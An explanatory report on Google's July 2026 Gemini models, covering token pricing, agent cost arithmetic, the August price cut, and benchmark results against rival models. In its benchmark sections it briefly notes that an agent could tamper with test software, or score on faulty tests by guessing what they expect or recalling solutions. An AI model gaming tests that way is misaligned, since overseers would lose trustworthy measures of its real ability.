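# Google's July 2026 Gemini release: 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber

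## The Gemini Flash models before July 2026 and what Google released

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, which its laboratory Google DeepMind develops. Google uses the models in its own products, such as the Gemini app and Google Search, and sells access to outside developers. On 21 July 2026 it announced three new ones: Gemini 3.6 Flash, for coding and office work; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for very large volumes of simple tasks; and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for finding and repairing security holes in software. All three belong to Google's cheaper lines, and Google promoted them mainly on efficiency because Gemini 3.5 Flash had made the Flash line expensive two months earlier.

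### Tiers, tokens and thinking levels

Google sells Gemini in three tiers. Pro models are the largest and most capable, Flash models are fast and mid-priced, and Flash-Lite models are the fastest and cheapest. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* places Flash between "deep-reasoning Pro models and high-throughput Flash-Lite models". Throughput is the amount of work a model does in a given time.

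A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. A small image counts as 258 tokens, and a second of audio as 32. Developers pay one price per input token (what the model reads) and a higher price per output token (what it writes). A Gemini model can reason at length before it answers, and Google charges for that reasoning at the output price, even though the user may never see it.

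In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking the model for code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. The request used 11 input tokens and the reply 14,403 output tokens. At $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, the request cost a tiny fraction of a cent and the reply just under 13 cents.

Developers can limit how much the model reasons by choosing one of four thinking levels. In its developer guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google recommends minimal for chat and quick facts, low for code and agent work that needs few steps, medium for most tasks, and high for hard mathematics and the most difficult code. Even at minimal, the model may reason a little.

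An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, called turns. In each turn it calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and reads the result. The model also rereads the earlier conversation at every turn, and the developer pays for that text each time, so the cost of a job depends on the number of turns as well as the price per token. If each turn adds one equal portion of text, a 10-turn job means reading 55 portions and a 20-turn job means reading 210, so doubling the turns nearly quadruples the reading. Google's 90% discount on cached input, which is text it has already processed and stored, reduces the cost of rereading but does not eliminate it.

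Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index, and also publishes the cost of running each model on all of them. This cost is useful because it reflects both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses.

### How Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the price of the Flash tier

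Until May 2026, Flash models were cheap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the generation before Gemini 3, costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Gemini 3 Flash followed in December 2025 at $0.50 and $3. Google said it offered strong performance at "less than a quarter the cost of 3 Pro" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Gemini 3 Flash*).

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its developer conference, Google I/O, on 19 May 2026. It cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, three times the prices of Gemini 3 Flash. This raised Flash's price per token from a quarter to three quarters of that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest Gemini then on sale. The cost of a full run of the Intelligence Index rose even more, according to figures that Willison collected from Artificial Analysis.

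| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost to run the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $278 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $892 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (high thinking level) | $1.50 | $9.00 | $1,552 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash cost about 5.5 times as much to run as Gemini 3 Flash and 75% more than the Pro model, even though its price per token was 25% lower than Pro's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) attributes the difference to input tokens, which increased a lot, mainly because the model took more turns on agent tasks. Output was almost unchanged, at 73 million tokens compared with 72 million for Gemini 3 Flash.

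At the published price of $9 per million, 73 million output tokens cost about $657, which leaves roughly $895 of the bill for input. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash leaves about $62 for input. Input spending therefore grew about fourteenfold, while the price per input token only tripled.

The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 49 turns per agent task, the most of any model in the comparison, against 23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model also carries its earlier reasoning forward from turn to turn, a new feature that may have added to the tokens it read. Google told developers that the feature improves performance on complex tasks but may increase token use.

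Artificial Analysis ran Gemini 3.5 Flash at the high thinking level, which had been the default for Gemini 3 Flash. Google lowered the default to medium for the new model, describing that level as faster and more cost-efficient, so a developer who kept the defaults would probably have seen a smaller jump than 5.5 times. The tripled token prices applied at every thinking level.

Buyers did get a better model for the money. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on the Intelligence Index, nine points above Gemini 3 Flash, and measured its output at more than 280 tokens per second, about 70% faster. On GDPval-AA, a test of practical agent work, its Elo rating (a score computed from head-to-head comparisons) rose from 1204 to 1656, compared with 1314 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was weaker at coding, where The Decoder reported a score of 45 on Artificial Analysis' separate coding index, ten points below Gemini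 3.1 Pro, even though Google was recommending the model for coding agents.

Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, said that Gemini 3.5 Flash could finish long tasks "often at less than half the cost of other frontier models". That is true compared with its rivals' most expensive settings. Willison lists $5,117 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort and $3,357 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting. But GPT-5.5 at medium cost $1,199, less than Gemini 3.5 Flash at high, and Google's own Pro model cost even less. The education company DeepLearning.AI concluded in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* that the Flash name no longer implied a clear cost advantage for agent work. It compared the new Flash to Anthropic's mid-tier Sonnet models rather than to the company's small, cheap Haiku line.

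Some developers were angry. In *Flash 3.5 is not a suitable replacement for Flash 3.0*, a thread on Google's forum, one user granted that Gemini 3.5 Flash was cheaper per token than Gemini 3.1 Pro but complained that its heavy token use cancelled out the saving in practice. Google acknowledged the higher price in its migration advice and pointed cost-sensitive customers to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much less capable model. Gemini 3 Flash stayed on sale, but only as a preview that Google had not declared stable for production use. A company that wanted a stable mid-range Gemini model for its agents therefore had to pay the new price, settle for a lower-tier model or switch to another provider.

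It was becoming easier to switch from Gemini to other models. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported that the July release came during a surge in the use of open models, which anyone can download and run and which can cost less. In Axios' view, AI companies were shifting from competing on benchmark scores to competing to offer the best model at the lowest price. Google also had its own reasons to want a model that wasted fewer tokens, because it had made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search.

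### The three models of 21 July

Google opened *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* by saying that developers of agents needed fewer tokens per task, shorter waits and more reliable results. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google calls its "workhorse", is the main model of the release. It takes over from Gemini 3.5 Flash in coding, document work and analyzing images and charts, with the same input price and a lower output price.

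Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is for work where speed and volume matter most, such as translation, sorting, searching and extracting data from documents. Google also intends it as a subagent, an agent that another agent starts and assigns part of a task. In one of Google's demonstrations, 3.6 Flash directs the work while 3.5 Flash-Lite produces 25 web designs.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber finds vulnerabilities in code, checks that they are real and writes fixes. It works inside CodeMender, Google DeepMind's code security agent, and Google is restricting it to governments and trusted partners. SiliconANGLE's headline describes the model as a bug-hunter that Google "keeps on a leash" (*Google expands Gemini with cheaper models and a bug-hunter*, 2026).

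The two public models became available the same day, and the general public could use both in the Gemini app. Developers could use Google AI Studio or Android Studio to access them through the Gemini API, which lets outside software send requests to the models. Businesses could use both on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's cloud service for building agents. Google also added Gemini 3.6 Flash to the Gemini Enterprise app and to Antigravity, its tool for programming with agents, and began rolling out 3.5 Flash-Lite in Google Search. Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's largest model of the generation, was still in testing with partners and had no release date.

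Google released both models as generally available, its term for stable and ready for production, without a preview like the one for Gemini 3 Flash. The default thinking level is medium for 3.6 Flash and minimal for 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google advises raising the Flash-Lite level for subagents, which may otherwise stop using their tools too early. The API now ignores settings that control the randomness of replies and rejects any request in which the developer has already written the beginning of the model's answer.

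Some of the replacements Google recommends for its older models are in a different tier. It recommends 3.6 Flash as the successor to 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and 3.5 Flash-Lite as the successor to 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash. The new Flash-Lite costs the same as 2.5 Flash. A customer who keeps the same budget from one generation to the next may therefore have to move down a tier, though the cheaper tier has become more capable.

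### Specification and descent

The two new public models have the same input and output limits as Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each accepts text, images, audio and video, up to 1,048,576 tokens at a time. This limit, called the context window, is roughly 630,000 to 840,000 English words, and Google rounds it to 1M tokens. Each model can write at most 65,536 tokens (64K) in one reply, and only as text. Both also include computer use, the ability to operate a program through its screen as a person would, as a built-in tool.

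Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). It is not a reduced version of 3.5 Flash, though the names suggest it is. Google DeepMind publishes a model card for each model, a short document on its origins, test results and safety. The card for the earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), lists Gemini 3 Pro as its basis.

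Gemini 3.6 Flash is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026), which is based on Gemini 3 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026), which is in turn based on Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, 2025). *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes Flash Cyber as 3.5 Flash with further training on security work, so it and Gemini 3.6 Flash are both based on the same model despite their different version numbers. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite share a version number but are related only through Gemini 3 Pro.

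It is hard to tell how much each new model retains from the model it was built from. For the architecture and training data of 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind refers readers to the model card for 3.5 Flash, which refers them to the card for 3 Flash. Yet the knowledge cutoff, the latest date a model's knowledge covers, moved from January 2025 in 3.5 Flash to March 2026 in 3.6 Flash, so Google must have trained the newer model on a good deal of new data. Google DeepMind also gives March 2026 as the cutoff for 3.5 Flash-Lite, but warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025.

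## How Gemini 3.6 Flash cuts the cost and time of a task

Gemini 3.6 Flash generates fewer output tokens than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google charges less for each one. But Google did not lower the input price at launch, and input makes up much of the cost of running agents. The average cost of a task on the Intelligence Index fell by only about 15%. The average time fell by half, mainly because the new model generated output faster in pre-launch tests.

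### How the bill adds up

The cost of a task has three parts:

cost per task = (new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × discounted input price) + (output tokens × output price)

3.6 Flash launched at $1.50 per million new input tokens, $0.15 per million cached ones and $7.50 per million output tokens. Google halves these prices for batch jobs and adds 80% for priority service.

Input can make up most of an agent's cost, even with the 90% discount on cached text. Suppose a job takes 20 turns, and in each turn the model receives 4,000 tokens of new material, such as a file or an error message, and writes 1,000 tokens. It also rereads everything from the earlier turns at the cached price. Over the whole job it reads 80,000 new tokens (12 cents), rereads 950,000 cached tokens (14 cents) and writes 20,000 tokens (15 cents). The total is about 41 cents, almost two thirds of it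 for input.

Cutting the output of this job to 15,000 tokens saves more money if the model does it by taking fewer turns. If it still takes 20 turns but writes a quarter less in each, the bill falls by 11%, to 37 cents. If it writes just as much per turn but finishes in 15 turns, the bill falls by 32%, to 28 cents, because it also receives less new material and rereads the conversation fewer times.

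Some charges fall outside the formula. At the standard rate, Google charges developers $1 per hour to store a million cached tokens. It also charges $14 per 1,000 Google searches after the first 5,000 each month, so ten paid searches by an agent add 14 cents to the bill. The trade publication PPC Land points out that tool calls take time and that outside companies often charge for them, which is another reason to want fewer steps.

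### Savings on the Intelligence Index

Google said that 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash on the Intelligence Index, and up to 65% fewer on some benchmarks, such as DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs. It also said that the model needed fewer reasoning steps and tool calls. The output price fell by 17%, from $9 to $7.50 per million tokens. Together, the lower token use and lower price reduce output spending on the index by about 31% (0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69).

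The total cost fell by much less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) gives an average cost per task of $0.50 for the new model and $0.59 for the old one, both at the high thinking level. These averages include cached input and hidden reasoning, and weight the cost per task on each test by that test's share of the index.

The fall from $0.59 to $0.50 is a 15% decrease, though Artificial Analysis describes it as about 18%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even the largest fall consistent with those rounded costs is just under 17%. The company may have divided the nine-cent saving by the new cost instead of the old one, which gives exactly 18%.

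The model's speed helps estimate how much of the cost is output. Artificial Analysis measured 3.6 Flash at 304 output tokens per second and 1.3 minutes per task, enough time to generate about 23,700 tokens. If that is 17% less than 3.5 Flash generated, the older model generated about 28,600.

| Average Intelligence Index task | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens (estimate) | 28,600 | 23,700 | −17% |
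| Output price per million tokens | $9.00 | $7.50 | −17% |
| Output cost (estimate) | $0.26 | $0.18 | −31% |
| Input cost, including cached input (estimate) | $0.33 | $0.32 | −3% |
| Total cost (measured) | $0.59 | $0.50 | −15% |

The token counts are approximate because Artificial Analysis reports speed in OpenAI tokens as a standard unit, while Google bills in Gemini tokens. The model may also have spent part of the 1.3 minutes waiting for tools. If so, it generated fewer tokens than the table shows, and input made up an even larger share of the cost.

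On these estimates, almost all of the saving came from output. Input cost 32 cents per task, which would buy about 213,000 tokens at the full price, or nine for every output token. The true ratio is probably much higher, because much of the input would have been cached and charged at a lower price. Artificial Analysis assumes seven cached tokens for every two new ones when it calculates average prices. With that mix, 32 cents would buy about 710,000 input tokens, or 30 for every output token.

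Google says 3.6 Flash takes fewer steps, but its input spending changed little. Taking far fewer turns on the index's agent tests should have lowered that spending noticeably, because the model would have reread much less text. Either the reduction in turns was small on these tests or the model read more in each turn.

The saving is larger in figures that Velokey, a company that sells access to AI models, quotes from Artificial Analysis' model pages. The cost of running the whole index fell by 30%, from $1,040.88 to $726.70, and output fell from 75 million tokens to 59 million. At the published prices, output accounts for about $675 of the first cost and $443 of the second. The rest, which is mostly input, fell by 22%.

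The two measures probably differ because they weight the tests differently. A test with thousands of questions counts for more than one with a few dozen in the cost of a full run, whereas each test has a fixed weight in the cost per task, regardless of how many questions it has. Which result is more useful depends on the work. A developer whose tasks involve little reading and a lot of writing could save up to about 31% if the model also writes 17% less on those tasks. For agents that read far more than they write, 15% is the more cautious estimate.

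Neither total can be compared with the $1,552 that 3.5 Flash cost to run in May, because in June Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index and began to include the discount for cached input. Including the discount brought its figures closer to what developers pay and lowered the reported cost of models that reread a lot of text.

### Larger savings on DeepSWE

Gemini 3.5 Flash was unusually wordy on the DeepSWE benchmark, so its successor had more to cut. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), published by Datacurve, the company that makes the benchmark, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 276,000 output tokens, 86 steps and $7.34 per task at the medium thinking level. The model wrote more than any of the other seven compared. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, took almost as many steps (82) but wrote only 46,000 tokens.

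At $9 per million, 276,000 output tokens cost about $2.48. A 65% reduction leaves about 97,000, which cost about $0.73 at the new price. Output spending therefore falls by 71%, a much larger drop than on the index.

Even here, output was only a third of the original bill. The other $4.86 was mostly input, and if that stayed the same, the task would cost about $5.60, or 24% less. The actual saving was probably greater, because text the model never writes does not come back as input in later turns, and any turns it skips reduce rereading further. Google's 65% figure covers only output tokens, so the full saving can't be calculated from it.

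It is also the most favorable number Google gave. PPC Land warned that a budget based on it assumes the best case. 97,000 tokens is still about twice what GPT-5.5 generated.

### Why each task takes half the time

Artificial Analysis found that the average time per task fell from 2.7 minutes to 1.3. The time is roughly the number of output tokens divided by the speed at which the model writes them.

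At 28,600 tokens in 2.7 minutes, 3.5 Flash generates about 176 tokens per second. Velokey quotes a similar figure, 165, from Artificial Analysis' page for the model, which suggests that the estimated token counts are about right. 3.6 Flash generates 304 tokens per second, about 70% more than the 176 calculated for 3.5 Flash.

Gemini 3.6 Flash's faster output shortened the average task considerably more than its 17% reduction in tokens did. The task would have taken about 2.2 minutes with only the reduction in tokens, and about 1.6 minutes with only the faster output.

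Speed is less dependable than token use. The number of tokens depends mostly on the model and the task, but speed also depends on how much hardware Google assigns to the model and how many customers are using it. Datacurve stopped publishing task times, calling them "an inconsistent metric", because they varied with the testing machine and the load on the model's provider.

Gemini 3.5 Flash slowed after its launch, when it ran at more than 280 tokens per second. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reported 204 soon afterward, and the speed was around 170 by the time of the comparison with 3.6 Flash. Heavy public use is a likely cause, though Google could also have changed how it runs the model.

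The July comparison therefore measured 3.6 Flash before its public release and 3.5 Flash after two months of public use. At its launch speed of 280 tokens per second, 3.5 Flash would have needed about 1.7 minutes for the average task. 3.6 Flash is about a quarter faster than that, mostly because it writes fewer tokens.

It is unclear how well 3.6 Flash kept its speed after launch. Velokey's article gives 303.6 tokens per second, but this is so close to the pre-launch result that it is probably the same measurement. If 3.6 Flash slowed down as much as its predecessor did, it would run at about 190 tokens per second and take about 2.1 minutes per task. That would still be an improvement on 2.7 minutes, but a much smaller one than Artificial Analysis' headline, "Halving Time per Task", suggests.

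### When the model takes fewer steps, and when it takes more

Google's developer guide *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* says that 3.6 Flash is less prone to "execution loop spiraling". In these loops, an agent repeats an action without getting closer to a result. It might run a test, see it fail, make a similar change and run the test again. Because the agent also rereads its failed attempts each round, a long loop can cost more than the useful part of the job.

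Google also says the model writes better code on the first attempt and needs fewer rounds of debugging. Google Cloud adds that less of the code fails to compile or needs revision. When a developer asks only for a diagnosis, the model is less likely to start editing files, which saves the work of undoing those edits. These are Google's own observations, and neither guide gives numbers for them.

The new model sometimes takes more steps than 3.5 Flash because it more often runs a short program to inspect the problem before changing anything. On complicated server code, this can reveal the cause of a fault and prevent several wrong repairs. On a simple web page or script, which 3.5 Flash would have written immediately, the inspection is often unnecessary, and the developer pays for the extra turn. Google Cloud advises developers of such agents to watch for these calls.

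The model can also stop too early. Google Cloud warns that the model's tendency to use fewer steps may cause "early exits" in long conversations that need many rounds of work. A user who has to send the model back to finish the job pays for it to read the conversation again, which can cancel out the saving. Google Cloud recommends testing for this before switching an existing application to 3.6 Flash.

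Tool calls can also fail occasionally if a developer's instructions require the model to write structured text, such as a progress note in XML, immediately before the call. Google Cloud suggests having the model submit the note through a separate tool call. Developers who reuse their old instructions unchanged may pay for failed calls and retries.

### The price cut in August

Three weeks after the release, Google cut prices by far more than it had in July. It launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, which Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes as half the original price of 3.6 Flash. The discount also applies to 3.6 Flash, according to a footnote in the new model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

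The August price cut applied to new input, cached input and output, so it halved the whole token bill. At the discounted prices, the average task in Artificial Analysis' July test would cost about $0.25 with 3.6 Flash. That is 58% less than with 3.5 Flash, which Google still listed at $1.50 and $9 in August. Most of that difference comes from the discount rather than the model's efficiency.

The discount also makes 3.7 Flash look cheaper than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model costs $0.40 per task at the high thinking level, 30% less than 3.6 Flash. This compares the discounted price of 3.7 Flash with the full price of 3.6 Flash, which works out to about $0.57 per task. (The July figure was $0.50, but Artificial Analysis had probably revised its tests since then, as the score of 3.6 Flash had also changed, from 50 to 52.) At full price, 3.7 Flash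 would cost $0.80 per task, about 40% more than 3.6 Flash.

Gemini 3.7 Flash also takes longer, at 1.7 minutes per task, even though it generates text faster, at about 340 tokens per second. That works out to roughly 35,000 output tokens per task, more than 3.5 Flash generated in the July test. Google says that 3.7 Flash "thinks more diligently" and puts more effort into planning and tool calls. It scores four points higher on the Intelligence Index, so customers get a more capable model for the extra tokens.

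Developers can limit the cost by lowering the thinking level. Artificial Analysis found that 3.7 Flash cost $0.26 per task at medium, 35% less than at high. Medium is also the default for 3.6 Flash, so customers who keep that setting probably pay less per task than was measured in the July test. On 1 January 2027, 3.6 Flash returns to its launch prices of $1.50 and $7.50.

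## What Gemini 3.6 Flash does better, and where rivals beat it

Gemini 3.6 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all eight benchmarks that Google published with it. The biggest gains were in long programming jobs, machine learning and finding details in very long texts. Some of the other gains were small enough to be due to chance, and Artificial Analysis found no overall improvement on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 beat 3.6 Flash at software engineering and office work.

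### Google's comparison

Google DeepMind published these scores in the model card for 3.6 Flash. A dash means that the card has no score.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming jobs) | 49% | 37% | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set (changes to existing software) | 58.7% | 55.1% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
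| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 78.0% | 76.2% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning) | 63.9% | 49.7% | 47.6% | 43.2% | 66.9% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, Elo) | 1421 | 1349 | 1584 | 1535 | 1607 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 83.0% | 78.4% | 72.6% | — | 81.2% |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts), no tools | 85.2% | 84.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts), with tools | 89.4% | 84.9% | — | — | 88.3% |
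| GDM-MRCR v2 (long texts), 128K tokens | 91.8% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 71.6% |
| GDM-MRCR v2 (long texts), 1M tokens | 54.0% | 26.6% | — | — | — |

The new model also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs more per token, on every test in the card. The margin ranged from 2 points on charts without tools to 37 points on DeepSWE, where the Pro model solved 12% of tasks.

Scores from different companies are harder to compare, partly because a model working as an agent can score higher with a better harness, the software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers the May tests of 3.5 Flash, the company ran the Gemini models itself on several benchmarks and took most rivals' scores from their developers, generally using results for each rival's highest reasoning setting. If Google did the same in July, a gap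 of two or three points between companies may come from the test setup. The comparison between the two Flash models is more reliable, since Google probably tested them in much the same way.

### Software engineering

DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks for 91 open-source projects, in five languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which makes it less likely that a model was trained on the answers. The agent receives a description of a change to make and works on a copy of the project without internet access. When it finishes, it commits its code, which records the changes in the project's history.

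According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a script grades the agent's work by extracting its committed changes, applying them to a clean copy of the project and running tests the agent has never seen. The tests check how the program behaves, so a correct solution passes even if it is organized differently from Datacurve's own. Because grading happens in a separate environment, the agent can't pass by tampering with the test software.

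According to Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, each model attempts all 113 tasks four times, and its score (pass@1) is the share of attempts that succeed. Attempts that run out of time or overflow the context window count as failures.

3.6 Flash scored 49%, up from 37% for 3.5 Flash, so it solves about 14 more of the 113 tasks in an average run. Datacurve gives a margin of error of two points for the older model, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. A different thinking level could explain some of it, because 3.5 Flash scored 37% at medium and the model card lists no level for the new score.

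The test setup can affect a score almost as much as the model does. When Datacurve introduced version 1.1 in June, 3.5 Flash's score rose from 28% to 37%, though the model hadn't changed. This was the largest shift among the ten configurations Datacurve ran on both versions. The company had changed how it ran and graded the agents, repaired some tasks and removed unreliable tests. Google compares the two Flash models on version 1.1, so the revision doesn't explain the 12-point gain, but comparing 49% with the original 28% would overstate the gain by nine points.

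Google cited DeepSWE as evidence of "fewer unwanted code edits and reduced execution loops". The score measures neither directly, because an attempt passes or fails regardless of how many edits and loops it took. The large drop in output tokens on this benchmark is better evidence of shorter loops.

GPT-5.6 Luna solved 67% of the tasks, about 20 more tasks than 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.5 got the same score as Luna in June, at its highest setting. Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had a smaller lead over 3.6 Flash, of five points.

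SWE-Bench Pro uses changes that programmers had already made to real software. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) searched each project's history for consecutive versions where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. The model receives the older version, a description of the problem, a list of requirements and any function names the tests expect.

The model's code has to pass tests that failed on the old version, which shows that the model solved the problem, and tests that already passed, which shows that it broke nothing else. On average, the original programmers' solutions changed 107 lines across four files.

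Google reports results for the public set, which has 731 tasks from 11 projects. Since anyone can access these projects, a model may have seen the solutions in training. Deng and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by choosing projects whose licenses they expected to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also built a set from startups' private code, where scores were much lower. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones. Deng and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difficulty of business software, though familiarity with the public code could also have contributed.

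Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 3.6 points on the public set, or about 26 tasks, which is small compared with the number of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the same 731 tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers, working five to a task, identified 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete fixes. In one task, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

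OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the audit. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user who audited the whole benchmark, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure differs partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

Both Flash models faced the same faulty tasks, so the faults don't necessarily favor either one. But a model can gain points on such tasks without being better at programming, by guessing what a bad test expects or remembering the original solution. The same caution applies to the rivals' leads of four to six points.

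Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command-line task, such as compiling a program or configuring a server, and checks the result with automated tests. 3.6 Flash gained only 1.8 points, which is too little to establish an improvement. The score Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same version of the test and with the same harness, rose by almost twice as much, from 70.3% in the May card to 73.8% in July. The May figure came from a public leaderboard, and Google may have run the test itself for the July figure. All three rivals beat 3.6 Flash, by 2.4 to 6.7 points.

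### Machine learning and computer use

OpenAI built MLE-Bench from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. An agent receives the data and the rules, writes and trains a machine learning model, and submits its predictions. The usual score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal against the human entrants.

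Gemini 3.6 Flash improved by 14 points on this test, the largest gain on any of the coding benchmarks. It came within three points of Claude Sonnet 5 and finished 16 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna, even though Luna was far better on DeepSWE. The best model for changing a large program may therefore not be the best for training a predictive model.

Google describes the result as a significant improvement in machine learning research. Kaggle competitions cover only part of that work, because the organizers have already chosen the question, the data and the measure of success, which researchers usually have to work out themselves.

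OSWorld-Verified tests whether an agent can use a desktop computer. The agent looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard to complete a task such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A script then checks whether the file or setting is correct. In its May tests, Google allowed the agent up to 100 steps and one attempt per task, and averaged the results of five runs.

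3.6 Flash scored 83.0%, up from 78.4%. It led Luna by ten points but Sonnet 5 by less than two, which is a small lead if the two companies used different harnesses. It also beat the results Google DeepMind had listed in May for GPT-5.5 (78.7%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.0%), then OpenAI's and Anthropic's entries at the top of the comparison.

### Office work

GDPval-AA tests how well AI agents do office work. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the tasks come from GDPval, an OpenAI dataset that covers 44 occupations in nine industries. The agent can search the web and run programs. It might have to turn a folder of reference files into a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

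The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* explains how the version in use in July is scored. It has 220 tasks. A panel of AI judges compares two models' work on the same task, without knowing which model produced which, and picks a winner. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, on a scale where human experts' work rates about 1000.

The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

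expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

Gemini 3.6 Flash is 72 points ahead of 3.5 Flash, so the judges should prefer its work in about 60% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 is 186 points ahead of 3.6 Flash and should beat it about 74% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna should beat it 72% of the time and Grok 4.5 66%. The new Flash is therefore somewhat better than the old one at office work, but it trails these three rivals by more than it improved.

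3.6 Flash's rating of 1421 is also far above the rating for human experts. This doesn't mean it could do their jobs, because each task has clear instructions and a single final product, whereas office workers often have to find out what a client wants and revise their work several times. AI judges may also reward attractive formatting over sound content. When OpenAI tested its own automated grader on GDPval, it agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

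The 1349 for Gemini 3.5 Flash isn't comparable to the 1656 it received in May, because Artificial Analysis in June changed the scale, the judges and the number of turns allowed. On the old scale, the model scored 1658 at the medium thinking level and 1656 at high, so extra reasoning made practically no difference to its office work.

### Long texts and charts

Google DeepMind created GDM-MRCR to test whether a model can find the right passage in a long text. The model reads a very long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request eight times, such as asking for a poem on the same subject. It then has to reproduce the answer to one of those requests, for example the third. A keyword search would find all eight, so the model also has to keep track of their order. The score depends on how closely its reply matches the original answer.

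The 128K score is an average over conversations of up to about 128,000 tokens. It rose from 77.3% to 91.8% with 3.6 Flash, closing almost two thirds of the gap to a perfect score. The 1M score, which covers only conversations that nearly fill the context window, doubled from 26.6% to 54.0%, but the model is still much less reliable at that length. A developer who needs an exact passage from a million tokens of text would do better to search for the relevant part first and give the model only that.

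Google ran this test itself for every model in the May comparison, so differences in method are less of a concern than on the coding benchmarks. At 128K, 3.6 Flash beat Grok 4.5 by 10 points, Luna by 17 and Sonnet 5 by 20, but GPT-5.5 had scored higher in May, at 94.8%. Google gave no 1M scores for other companies' models in either month. In May it said this was because the longest conversations did not fit into those models' context windows.

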